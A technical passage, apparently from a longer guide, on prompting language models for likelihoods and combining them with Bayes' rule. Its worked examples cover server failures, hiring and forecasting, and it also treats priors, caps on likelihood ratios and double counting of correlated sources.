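Descriptions should also be equally detailed. Extra detail gives the model more to match against the evidence, and it narrows the state without changing the prior. In the server example, hardware faults cause 20% of failures and produce the log line 60% of the time. Suppose a quarter of these hardware faults are failing disk controllers, which produce the line 90% of the time, while the rest produce it 50% of the time. If someone describes the hardware state as "a failing disk controller" and the other as "a configuration error", the model may correctly answer 0.9 for the hardware state. Combining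 that with the 20% prior for all hardware faults gives a posterior of 0.69 instead of 0.60.

A state called "none of these" also needs a description. It may be necessary for covering every case, but its name alone gives the model nothing specific to assume. If asked how probable a disk timeout is when the cause is "something else", a model might give a low number because the phrase suggests no reason for a timeout, or a high one because anything could have happened. It is better to name the most likely remaining causes, such as a power cut, a network failure or a software bug, and ask about each separately. For causes that nobody has thought of, one option is to use the frequency of the log line across server failures in general as the likelihood.

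### The likelihood of "not H"

The same difficulty arises whenever a user compares a hypothesis H with its negation. "The applicant can't do the job" covers many kinds of applicant, and each kind may predict the evidence differently. Statisticians call such a hypothesis *composite*. If the alternatives to H are a₁, a₂ and so on, then

P(e | not H) = [P(e | a₁) × P(a₁) + P(e | a₂) × P(a₂) + …] / [P(a₁) + P(a₂) + …]

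The likelihood of "not H" is an average of the likelihoods under the alternatives, weighted by their priors. It therefore depends on how common the alternatives are relative to one another, even when the prior of H stays the same.

Suppose that 10% of applicants at each of two companies can do the job, and the rest are either beginners or experienced but weak programmers. The evidence is a résumé that shows three years as a software developer. Its likelihood is 0.6 for applicants who can do the job, 0.05 for beginners, and 0.6 for the experienced but weak programmers. Company B asks for experience in its advertisement, so fewer beginners apply there.

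| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners among applicants who can't do the job | 80% | 20% |
| Experienced but weak programmers among them | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood of the résumé for those who can't do the job | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.6 / 0.16 = 3.75 | 0.6 / 0.49 ≈ 1.22 |
| Posterior that the applicant can do the job | 0.29 | 0.12 |

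The résumé is fairly good evidence at Company A and almost worthless at Company B. A model told only to assume that "the applicant can't do the job" must guess the mixture, and its guess acts as a hidden prior, like the one in a final verdict. Likelihoods for composite states also can't safely be reused at another company unless the mixture there is the same.

The weights change as evidence arrives. At Company A, the résumé lowers the share of beginners among applicants who can't do the job from 80% to 25%, and the rest are experienced but weak programmers. Suppose the applicant then talks fluently about past projects on the phone, which has a likelihood of 0.8 for people who can do the job, 0.5 for experienced but weak programmers and 0.1 for beginners. With the new weights, the likelihood for "can't do the job" is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.40. The likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability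 that the applicant can do the job rises from 0.29 to 0.45. With the old weights, the likelihood would be 0.18 and the ratio about 4.4, so the probability would rise to 0.65.

So two items can be conditionally independent under each specific alternative but not under "not H". Asking the model for the likelihood under each alternative, then averaging the likelihoods outside the model with stated weights, avoids this problem. Nobody can list every alternative, but those that give the evidence very different likelihoods are worth separating. Amin's "clear reject" joins three such groups with "or": people without a degree, people without experience and people with warning signs. Their résumés have little in common, and the prompt doesn't specify what share of rejects each group makes up.

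### Experiments on rubric wording

The experiments relevant to how much a description's exact wording matters, from 2025 and 2026, all concern rubrics that ask for a verdict. None of them tested state descriptions in likelihood prompts, so their results suggest where problems may arise but not how large they would be.

The order of the text can affect a model's answers even when the content stays the same. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models a rubric that described scores from 1 to 5. They rearranged the five descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last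 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions about equally often.

They also had the judges score several criteria in one prompt. On a 5-point scale, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points for a typical criterion and by 0.80 in the most extreme case. To see whether such effects change decisions, they ranked four texts using the usual order of scores and again using an average over ten orders. The top-ranked text changed for 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may reflect ties, since a judge that reads a single order gives whole-number scores.

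Telling the model to ignore the order barely reduced the bias. Averaging over different orders worked better. Averaging over three orders gave 70% as much improvement in agreement with human raters as averaging over ten, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8% as much.

Paraphrasing can also shift scores. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same rubric in its original form, with the criteria reversed, and reworded. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with their own system, which converts the rubric into a checklist once and reuses it for every text. The gap was smaller when the rubric was short and simple. Without the fixed checklist, their system agreed less with human graders on all four datasets, though none of the drops was large compared with its margin of error.

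More detail in a description does not reliably help. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models grade 12,100 essays by English learners with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it or no rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed with experts slightly more with the full rubric than with the summary, but the difference was less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference. All three did better with either rubric than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric grew longer, because it gave higher grades. These models are now old, but the differences between them are still a reason to test the length of a description with the model that will use it.

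*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges needed both descriptions of the scores and a reference answer to match human ratings well. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yoshida's results, which also favour having some rubric for three of the four models, because leaving out the descriptions is a bigger change than shortening them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that researchers rarely vary both the level of detail and the choice of model in a single study.

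*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text, without seeing the answer being judged. This is partly to be expected, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The study doesn't establish that the wording caused the verdicts.

Wording effects could cause larger errors in likelihood prompts, because each state has its own description, and a bias in only one of them distorts the likelihood ratio. Suppose the wording for "can do the job" makes a model overstate the likelihood of each item of evidence under that state by a factor of 1.5. With one item, this has the same effect as starting with prior odds 1.5 times too high. With five items, the factor grows to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. An applicant whose correct probability is 0.10 would then get a probability of 0.46.

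A user can check how much the wording matters by rewording one description several times while keeping the evidence and the other descriptions fixed. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly tests verdicts by scoring the same answer with five rubrics of similar meaning. If the likelihood ratio for one résumé ranges from 2 to 6 across five versions of a description, the wording alone can triple the apparent strength of the evidence. Even the version that seems most sensible needs testing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a prompt with reordered or fully reworded criteria as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test.

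## Ways to ask for the likelihood

A state description tells the model what to assume, and the rest of the prompt tells it what to report about the evidence. Some of the formats in use do not measure a likelihood. We can compare formats using the server example, where the log line "write timeout on disk 0" appears in 60% of hardware failures and 10% of configuration failures, so a good format should lead to a likelihood ratio of about 6.

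### Token probabilities of the evidence

With token probabilities, the prompt does not ask a question. It describes the state and leads up to the evidence:

"A hardware fault made a server fail. The last line in its log was:"

After this opening, and a similar one for a configuration error, the tokens of the actual line might have these probabilities:

| Assumed cause | write | timeout | on | disk | 0 | Product |
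|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Configuration error | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The products have a ratio of 6, which comes entirely from "write" and "timeout" because the other tokens are equally probable under both causes.

The products' small size is harmless, but small errors accumulate in long texts. The search results in Murphy's forecasting system average 7,571 characters, or about 1,900 tokens. Suppose one state description makes the model overestimate every token's probability by 1%, perhaps because the description and the document are similar in style. Over 1,900 tokens, this would inflate the likelihood ratio by a factor of about 160 million. Dividing the log likelihood ratio by the number of tokens keeps the ratio small, but it also gives a long report no more weight than one average token. For the five-token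 log line, it would reduce the ratio from 6 to about 1.4.

Wording causes errors too, because the calculation covers only one phrasing of the message. Language models also tend to repeat words that have already appeared, so a state description that mentions "a failing disk" can raise the probability of the token "disk", even in a message that both causes produce equally often.

Token probabilities therefore suit short evidence with fixed wording, such as an error code or an automated message. They are much less suitable for news articles or résumés.

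### Written probabilities for a list of observations

If the possible observations fall into a few categories, the model can write down a probability for each:

"Suppose a hardware fault has made a server fail. How probable is it that the server's log contains (a) a disk write timeout, (b) some other disk message but no write timeout, or (c) no disk message? The three probabilities must add up to 1."

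The user asks the same question about a configuration error and then takes the figure for the real log's category, which is a likelihood.

Filbry and colleagues use the simplest version, with two categories, in their game of 20 Questions. They prompt the model to play the answerer, give it the animal it has supposedly chosen, and ask one question, such as "Does it swim?" Reasoning models write a probability for "Yes" and one for "No". Other models must reply with a single word, and the researchers rescale the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to one. Token probabilities cause few problems of length or wording here because the only possible observations are two fixed words.

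The model never sees which answer the game produced, which is an advantage over formats that show the evidence. After reading a log line, a model may be able to think of a reason why any cause would have produced it. If it has to divide its probability among several possible logs before it sees the real one, it can't adjust the figures to fit.

The user should define the categories carefully before looking at the evidence. A broad category such as "contains a disk message" is easy to judge, but "write timeout" and "disk healthy" then count as the same observation. A résumé has too many features to list completely, so the user has to choose a few, such as years in the industry, and ignore the rest.

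Models may also give figures that are too extreme. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that when models state their confidence, the figure is mostly between 80% and 100%, and that reasoning models rarely give mid-range values. Those findings concern direct answers, but if likelihoods also cluster near 100%, small changes in them can change the likelihood ratio a lot. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.99 under one state and 0.95 under the other. If the event doesn't occur, the likelihoods are 0.01 and 0.05, a ratio of 5. Had the model given 0.98 instead of 0.99, the ratio would be 2.5.

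Likelihoods of 0.1% and 0.4% differ by a factor of four, but both become zero when rounded to a whole percentage. When an observation is rare, it is safer to ask the model how many cases out of 10,000 would show it.

### Typicality scores

Amin and Murphy ask for a typicality score instead, with a separate call for each state. For the server, the prompt might be:

"Assume that a hardware fault made this server fail. How typical is the log below of such a failure? Answer with a whole number from 0 (completely atypical) to 10 (extremely typical)."

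Amin divides the score by ten and uses the result as a likelihood. Murphy adds 0.5 to each score and takes the ratio. The format works for any text and needs no list of categories. Amin also argues that people judge typicality more naturally than probability, and that models trained on human writing therefore do too.

But an observation can be typical without being probable. Suppose someone rolls either a 6-sided or a 100-sided die and gets a 4. A 4 is as typical as any other roll of either die, so both typicality scores should be 10 and their ratio is 1. The likelihoods are 1/6 and 1/100, a ratio of about 16.7 in favour of the 6-sided die. If the two dice were equally probable beforehand, the probability of the 6-sided die should rise to 0.94, but the typicality scores leave it at 0.5. If the same die is rolled three times and gives 4, 2 and 5, the likelihood ratio is about 4,600, while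 the ratio of the scores is still 1.

The error arises because typicality compares an observation with others that the same state could produce. One way to make this exact is to define typicality relative to the most probable observation:

typicality of e under h = P(e | h) / P(most probable observation | h)

The ratio of two typicality scores is then

likelihood ratio × P(most probable observation | h₂) / P(most probable observation | h₁)

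For the dice, this is 16.7 × (1/100) / (1/6) = 1, so a state gains no probability when its precise predictions come true. The same would happen with the server if a faulty disk controller always left one of six messages, while a software bug could leave any of a hundred, including those six.

When both states spread their probability about equally widely, the extra factor is close to 1, but the scores must still be proportional to the probabilities. Amin divides the scores by ten, which is justified because Bayes' rule needs likelihoods only up to a constant factor. That doesn't show that a score of 8 means four times the probability of a score of 2. In Amin's rubric, 8 means "quite typical" and 2 means "atypical", which could reasonably describe a log line that appears in 60% of cases under one state and 10% under the other. The likelihood ratio is then 6, but the scores give 4 in Amin's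 method and 8.5/2.5 = 3.4 in Murphy's.

Adding detail to the evidence can make it seem more typical of a hypothesis while lowering its likelihood. A log with both a write timeout and a bad-sector warning may look more typical of a hardware fault than one with only a write timeout. But a hardware fault cannot be more likely to produce both messages than to produce a write timeout with or without the warning.

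Another problem with Murphy's scale is that it defines 5 as "neutral". Evidence is neutral when two states predict it equally well, but each call tells the model to assume only one of them. To judge neutrality, the model has to consider the other state too, which undermines the reason for making separate calls.

Typicality scores are most useful for long, unstructured evidence, when the states are about equally broad and the user has past cases to check how strongly a given pair of scores favors one state over the other. They are a poor choice for comparing H with "not H", because "not H" usually covers many more possibilities.

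### Asking for the ratio

Since Bayes' rule needs only the ratio, a user can ask for it directly:

"How many times as often does the line 'write timeout on disk 0' appear after a hardware fault as after a configuration error? Give a number below 1 if it appears less often after a hardware fault."

The correct answer is 6, and the correct answer to a similar question about the dice is 16.7. People made judgments of this kind in the 1968 design by Edwards, Phillips and colleagues.

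Murphy tried asking a model for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The answers were too large and often had the wrong sign, so evidence against an outcome counted in its favour. In every comparison, forecasts that used these answers were worse than forecasts that used typicality scores.

The logarithm may be part of the problem. The natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.8, so a model that writes "6" for a ratio of 6 has given a ratio of about 400. It is also easy to get the sign wrong, because it depends on which state comes first in the fraction. The wording above avoids both mistakes, but Murphy's result is a reason to test it before relying on it. One simple test is to swap the two causes and ask again. If the first answer was 6, the second should be about 1/6.

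### Support labels

A model can also describe the strength of the evidence in words, which a program then converts into numbers:

"Possible causes of the failure are a configuration error, a hardware fault and a power cut. For each one, say whether the log below is strong evidence for it, strong evidence against it or irrelevant to it. Use only this log, and ignore how common each cause is."

Chen and colleagues use labels of this kind for forecasting questions with a fixed list of answers. When several answers can be true at once, their system converts the labels for each answer as follows:

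| Label | P(evidence) if the answer is true | P(evidence) if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.67 | 1.735 |
| Irrelevant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong opposition | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.18 | −1.735 |

The pair 0.85 and 0.15 assigns a ratio of 5.67 to every document that the model calls strong support. This happens to fit the log line well, since its ratio is 6, but a message with a ratio of 100 would also get 5.67. Chen and colleagues fixed the values before their final tests and used the same ones for every model. This prevents them from choosing values that suit the test questions, but it doesn't show that strong support from a model usually corresponds to a ratio near 5.67.

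The word "support" is also ambiguous. At the company where hardware faults cause only 5% of failures, the log line raises the probability of a hardware fault to 24%. A model could rate the line as strong support for a hardware fault, because it makes one much more probable than before, or as weak support, because a configuration error is still more likely. Only the first reading corresponds to a likelihood ratio. To prevent the second, Chen and colleagues instruct the model to report local likelihoods and explain how these differ from posterior probabilities. That instruction also suggests that the model sometimes writes numbers near the values in the table instead of a label.

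For numerical questions, such as how high Apple's share price will go on a certain day, their system asks the model for a value. The model extracts the most relevant price from each document and labels the information's type, quality and age. A fixed table turns these labels into a standard deviation, which determines how far the true answer could plausibly be from the extracted price. A recent opening price of $247.65 gets a standard deviation of $12.40, so it has a noticeable effect on the forecast. General headlines get $300 or more, which makes them almost irrelevant for a share that costs about $250.

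Labels are reasonable when nobody has the data to justify a finer scale. They also make the system's assumptions easy to inspect, and anyone who thinks 5.67 is too high can change it in one place.

### Factors and probability tables

All the formats so far take the evidence as a single item. Sometimes it is better to break the problem into variables and ask how they depend on one another. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. To fill in one line of a table, a user can ask:

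"A server has failed because of a hardware fault, and a scheduled backup was running at the time. What is the probability that its log contains a disk-latency warning?"

The full table might be:

| Cause of the failure | Backup running | Probability of a disk-latency warning |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | No | 0.07 |
| Configuration error | Yes | 0.87 |
| Hardware fault | No | 0.40 |
| Hardware fault | Yes | 0.90 |

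If a backup is running during 10% of failures of each kind, these figures average out to the 15% and 45% given earlier for the warning. But the warning's likelihood ratio in favour of a hardware fault is about 5.7 when no backup is running and only 1.03 when one is. The table shows this interaction, which the averages hide, but it requires more questions. A warning that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a table with 1,024 lines.

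Nafar and Venable (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested requests like this on 80 publicly available networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance. Asking for the conditional probabilities gave better estimates than random numbers, uniform distributions or methods that used the model's next-token probabilities. Random numbers are easy to beat, and the models may have seen some of the tables in training because the networks are public. The comparison with token probabilities is more useful, since it favours written answers for this kind of question. Nafar and Venable propose combining the model's estimates with real data, which makes sense when the data cover some rows of a table well and others hardly at all.

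A different approach comes from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, a system that chooses between two outcomes. In one of their examples, someone wants to use a phone while it charges and must choose a shorter or a longer cord. The system works in four steps:

1. A model imagines situations that favour each cord and summarises them as factors, each with a few possible values.
2. The model says whether each value favours the first outcome, the second or neither. The system discards factors that make no difference, such as the model of the phone.
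3. When the user adds a detail, such as "You will walk around the room", the model identifies which factor values it implies.
4. A formula combines the probabilities attached to the factor values. Where a factor's value is unknown, the system treats all of its values as equally probable.

The system starts by giving an outcome a probability of 75% if a factor value favours it, 50% if the value is neutral and 25% if the value favours the other outcome. The model rates each outcome on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for 128 random combinations of factor values, and the system adjusts the starting probabilities to try to reproduce these ratings.

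These are probabilities of an outcome given a factor, the reverse of a likelihood. Feng and colleagues chose them because, they say, likelihoods are much harder for a model to estimate and force it to speculate. They add that people also find likelihoods hard to judge. This seems to contradict the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's view that likelihoods are typically easier to determine than posteriors.

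The direction of cause and effect may explain the disagreement. A hardware fault produces log messages, so it is natural to ask how often it produces a particular one. But needing a longer cord doesn't make people walk around the room. Estimating how probable walking is among people who need a longer cord requires knowing how many people walk around and what other reasons there are for wanting a long cord. It is easier to ask which cord suits someone who walks around.

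The formula in *BIRD* still amounts to Bayes' rule, because it assumes that the two outcomes are equally probable beforehand. Under an even prior, a probability of 75% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3, and two such factors give a ratio of 9, or a probability of 90%. The calculation is correct only if the model also used an even prior when it judged each factor, so a hidden prior can make the result wrong.

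Feng and colleagues report that the system's probabilities agreed with human judgments more than 65% of the time, compared with about 30% for GPT-4. This supports the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that outcomes given factors are easier to estimate than factors given outcomes, because GPT-4's probabilities were direct answers, not likelihoods.

### Zeros and very large ratios

A likelihood of zero eliminates a state permanently, because zero times any later likelihood is still zero. Amin's method has no protection against this. If an applicant's résumé gets a typicality score of 0 for "strong hire", even a perfect score for the phone screen cannot raise the probability of that state above zero. Amin takes the median score of five models, so this happens only if at least three of them give a 0. If every state has a median of 0, the posterior is undefined because Bayes' rule requires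 dividing by zero.

Filbry and colleagues deliberately eliminate hypotheses, dropping an animal if the likelihood of any observed answer is 0.2 or lower. This keeps the list of candidates manageable, but the risk of dropping the true animal grows with the number of questions. If the true animal has a 5% chance of being dropped at each question, it has only a 36% chance of remaining after twenty.

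A *floor* prevents zeros by setting a minimum likelihood. Murphy's extra 0.5 has this effect, and it also caps the ratio. The most extreme pair of scores, 10 and 0, gives 10.5/0.5 = 21. The floor has its greatest influence at the bottom of the scale, where the difference between scores of 0 and 1 triples the ratio. At the top, the difference between 9 and 10 changes it by only about 11%. The table shows how much one item can count for in each system:

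| System | Largest likelihood ratio from one item |
|---|---|
| Amin, whole-number typicality scores | 10 if neither score is 0, otherwise infinite |
| Murphy, typicality scores with 0.5 added | 21 |
| Chen and colleagues, label of strong support | 5.67 |
| Chen and colleagues, check by a program with a definite answer | 199 |
| Feng and colleagues, initial label for a factor | 3 |

A low cap limits the damage from a misreading, but it also makes conclusive evidence look weak. If the prior odds of an event are 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 21 raises its probability to only about 2%, even if the evidence is an official announcement that the event has happened.

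It is better to base the cap on how often that kind of evidence is wrong. If an official results page shows the right result 99.5% of the time and falsely reports a given result 0.5% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 0.995/0.005 = 199. Chen and colleagues use these figures when a program can check an answer mechanically. For direct results and for reports that a number has crossed a threshold, they allow a log ratio of up to 3, or a ratio of about 20. The error rate should include the model's mistakes as well as the source's. If the model misreads one official page in fifty as reporting the opposite result, a ratio of 199 is too high.

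### Separate calls or one joint call

With separate calls, the model considers one state at a time. The main benefit is that it is less likely to divide 100% among the states, which would turn the likelihoods into a verdict. Amin and Murphy both give this reason. The problem is easy to check for in a joint call. If the model's figures for the possible causes sum to one on every log line, it is probably dividing 100% among them.

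With separate calls, the model may use the scale differently each time. A typicality score of 2 in one call and 1 in another could reflect a real difference or a slight change in standards, but either way it doubles the ratio in Amin's method. Filbry and colleagues found inconsistencies between separate chats, which suggests that this is a serious risk, although they tested forecasts, not likelihoods.

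A failed call can also distort the ratio. When a model doesn't return a number after three retries, Amin substitutes a likelihood of 0.5 for that model and state. If the model gave 0.1 for every other state, this substitution favours the state whose call failed by 5 to 1. Taking the median across models reduces the effect, and fewer than 1% of calls fail. In a system with one model, it would be safer to ignore the item under every state.

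Separate calls also cost more, since Amin's five models and four states require 20 calls per document. Chen and colleagues ask about all possible answers in one call, but they repeat the call ten times for each document. If the repeated answers disagree, their system moves the likelihood ratios closer to 1.

Murphy's log-ratio version gave poor results, but it differed from the typicality version in two ways. It used one joint call instead of two separate ones, and it used a different scale. Either change could have caused the errors, so the results do not show whether joint or separate calls are better.

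A joint call can keep the direction of the probabilities clear by asking for a full table, with a row for each state and a column for each possible observation. For the server, the row for hardware faults might be 0.6 for a write timeout, 0.2 for another disk message and 0.2 for no disk message. The prompt should say that each row must sum to one but the columns need not. The model can then compare the states directly, and the user can tell from a wrong total that it has confused the two directions. If the evidence is too varied for a table, the user can ask about each state in turn within one chat, then repeat this with the order reversed.

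### What to leave out of the prompt

The prompt should not include the prior, because the user will apply it later, and it would be counted twice if the model also took it into account. Suppose the user mentions in the prompt that hardware faults cause only 20% of failures, and the model lowers its likelihood for the log line from 0.6 to 0.3 because hardware faults are uncommon. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3, and the posterior for a hardware fault is 0.43 instead of 0.6.

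Including the running posterior in the prompt causes the same kind of error, since it contains the prior and all earlier evidence. If the user treats evidence items as conditionally independent, the prompt should also exclude the other items, as in Chen and colleagues' system.

The question should sometimes include earlier evidence, because Bayes' rule uses the likelihood of a second item given both the state and the first item, P(e₂ | h, e₁). Suppose the write timeout and the disk-latency warning often have the same cause. Given the timeout, the probability of the warning might be 0.70 for a hardware fault and 0.35 for a configuration error, so the ratio is 2 instead of 3. The two messages together then raise the probability of a hardware fault to 0.75, not 0.82. If a second document merely repeats the first, its probability given the first is close to 1 under every state, so the ratio is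 too.

The versions of Murphy's prompt that include a summary of earlier findings tell the model to judge only what the new evidence adds. Murphy removes the running probability from the summary, but similar estimates can remain. In an example about NextEra Energy's share price, the summary mentions a base rate above 0.5 and a trend analysis with "combined estimate of 0.41". Both are close to being forecasts, so deleting only the running probability still leaves the model with a good idea of the current answer. The summary should include the price history but no conclusions about it.

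The prompt needs to include how the evidence was found. A search for "NextEra Energy lawsuit" will return pages about lawsuits whether or not the company is in trouble. Without the search terms, a model may treat the number of such pages as significant. Murphy therefore includes the search query in most versions of the prompt.

The evidence text should be the same for every outcome. Murphy tests a step that shortens each set of search results to about 800 characters before the model judges them. The model that writes the summary is given the question and the search query, but not the outcome that the next prompt will assume. If it wrote a new summary for each outcome, it could select the facts that fit, and both likelihoods would be too high.

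## Combining the answers into a posterior

Once a model has supplied a likelihood for each state, a spreadsheet can do the rest. Take the four hiring states from Amin's experiment, and suppose that one résumé gets typicality scores of 2, 5, 8 and 6 out of 10. Amin treats a tenth of each score as the likelihood. Dividing each product of prior and likelihood by the total of the products, 0.331, gives the posterior:

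| State | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reject | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.39 |
| Phone screen | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| Interview | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.19 |
| Strong hire | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.04 |

"Clear reject" has the highest posterior, even though the résumé fits "interview" best. The résumé is four times as typical of an interview candidate as of a clear reject, but clear rejects are about eight times as common.

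The employer's best choice depends on the probability of every state and the cost of each mistake, not only on which state is most probable. In Amin's cost table, a wasted interview costs $2,500, while rejecting someone costs $5,000, $20,000 or $40,000 if the person belongs to the second, third or fourth state. For this applicant, the expected cost is about $7,200 for a rejection and $1,900 for an interview.

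If notes from a phone call then score 1, 4, 8 and 9, a second update changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.09. Updating on the phone call first and the résumé second would give the same result.

With many items, the products can become so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying, and subtract the largest total from each total before converting back.

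### Choosing the prior

Historical frequencies are the best source for a prior if the past cases resemble the present one. Amin's prior comes from 50,000 applications to five technology companies. If no such records exist and a user asks a model for a base rate, the question needs careful wording because it can contain evidence even when the prompt includes no documents. For example, "Will the minister resign over the leaked emails?" already includes the leak, so updating on a document that reports it would count the leak twice.

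The remaining option is a flat prior, which gives every state the same probability. Chen and colleagues fall back on an unbiased, conservative prior when they have no reliable base rate. The probabilities in a flat prior depend on how somebody has divided up the states, so it is less neutral than it may look. With four hiring states, the prior probability that an applicant is a strong hire is one quarter. If the employer merged the other three states into one, it would be one half.

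For the résumé above, a flat prior changes the posterior to 0.10, 0.24, 0.38 and 0.29, making "interview" the most probable. When Amin tested this change on 1,000 artificial applicants, the total cost of the decisions rose from $562,000 to $794,000, and the number of misclassified applicants rose from 176 to 387. Amin had drawn the applicants from the same prior that the system used, so the test compares a flat prior with a perfect one. A prior estimated from real records would be less accurate, but moderate errors had a much smaller effect. When Amin varied the prior within a plausible range, the cost changed by $18,000 to $42,000.

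Murphy uses a prediction market's price as the prior if a market exists, and 0.5 otherwise. A market price has the advantage of summarising what many traders believe. But because those traders have read the news, the price probably already reflects documents published before it was set, and multiplying in the likelihoods of those documents would count them twice.

### Evidence that shares a source

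Double counting is a risk whenever documents depend on one another. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic model for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

Suppose five websites copy one story, and the story has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of some event. Multiplying the five ratios gives 243, but the correct ratio is still 3. If the event had a prior probability of 0.1, a ratio of 3 would raise it to 0.25, while a ratio of 243 would raise it to 0.96.

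Amin argues that conditional independence is reasonable in hiring because writing a résumé and answering questions on the phone are separate processes that both depend on skill. But a broad state such as "interview" includes people of varying skill, and the more skilled ones will tend to do well at both. Amin's experiment couldn't detect this problem because the simulated phone calls depended only on the applicant's state.

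Many documents are neither independent nor exact copies. Five reporters may interview the same witness and each make their own mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial problem of this kind for which they could calculate the correct posterior. A statement is either true or false. Two sources each form a view of it, and each source's view reaches the reader through three reports, which can garble it. A single report is always right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied how closely the errors of reports from the same source go together. The table gives the value of three agreeing reports from one source:

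| Correlation between the reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.9 |

There is also a simple formula for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance. If k estimates have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For three reports this gives about 1.9 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.4 at 0.6, slightly more than the exact values in the table. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand reports are worth only about 3.3 independent ones.

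### Keeping one item per source

The simplest remedy is to group documents by source and use one from each group. This is exactly right for copies, but when reports from one source also contain independent information, it discards some of that information.

Shao and colleagues measured this loss by asking models for a posterior, with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their mean squared error relative to the correct posterior rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were copies.

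Taking the majority view of each source's reports works better than keeping only the earliest report. For independent reports, Shao and colleagues calculated a mean squared error of 0.019 for the majority rule and 0.045 for the earliest report. At a correlation of 0.3, the errors were 0.005 and 0.024, respectively.

The grouping can also go wrong. In Chen and colleagues' system, the model that judges a document also writes a short phrase naming the source. A program groups documents whose phrases match, ignoring word order, punctuation and common words. It can recognise "bafta_2026_longlist_leading_actress" and "bafta_longlist_2026_leading_actress" as the same source, but not two phrases that name the same source in different words.

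Chen and colleagues compared three ways of grouping on 60 questions. The Brier score measures accuracy, and the expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual success rates. Lower is better for both.

| Grouping | Average number of items kept | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| One item per source | 4.37 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
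| One item per website | 3.72 | 0.214 | 0.080 |

Grouping by source removed fewer than one document per question on average but nearly halved the calibration error. Grouping by website removed more documents, and the forecasts became slightly less accurate. A plausible reason is that it discarded real evidence, since a newspaper's website can carry several unrelated reports.

### Conditioning on earlier evidence

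A second remedy is to include the earlier items in the prompt, as with the two server messages. Multiplying the resulting likelihoods is correct whatever the dependence, because

P(e₁, e₂, e₃ | h) = P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h, e₁) × P(e₃ | h, e₁, e₂)

The model has to judge the overlap correctly, and the prompts grow longer with each item. The answers may also depend on the order of the items, although the order makes no difference in the formula.

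### Tempering

*Tempering* multiplies every log likelihood ratio by a factor α below one:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

This is the same as raising the combined ratio to the power α. For the five copied reports, α = 0.35 reduces the ratio from 243 to about 6.8, which is much closer to 3, and lowers the probability of the event from 0.96 to 0.43. Getting exactly 3 would take α = 0.2.

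The right value depends on the number of items as well as their correlation. By the formula for correlated estimates, it is about 1 / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. A factor of 0.35 suits five items with a correlation of about 0.46, but twenty items with the same correlation would need about 0.10. A single factor also weakens independent evidence as much as copies, as the table shows for four sets of five reports, each with a ratio of 3:

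| Five reports | Correct ratio | Multiply all | One per source | Temper at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copy one story | 3 | 243 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Four copies and one independent report | 9 | 243 | 9 | 6.8 |
| One witness, correlation 0.3 | about 12 | 243 | 3 | 6.8 |
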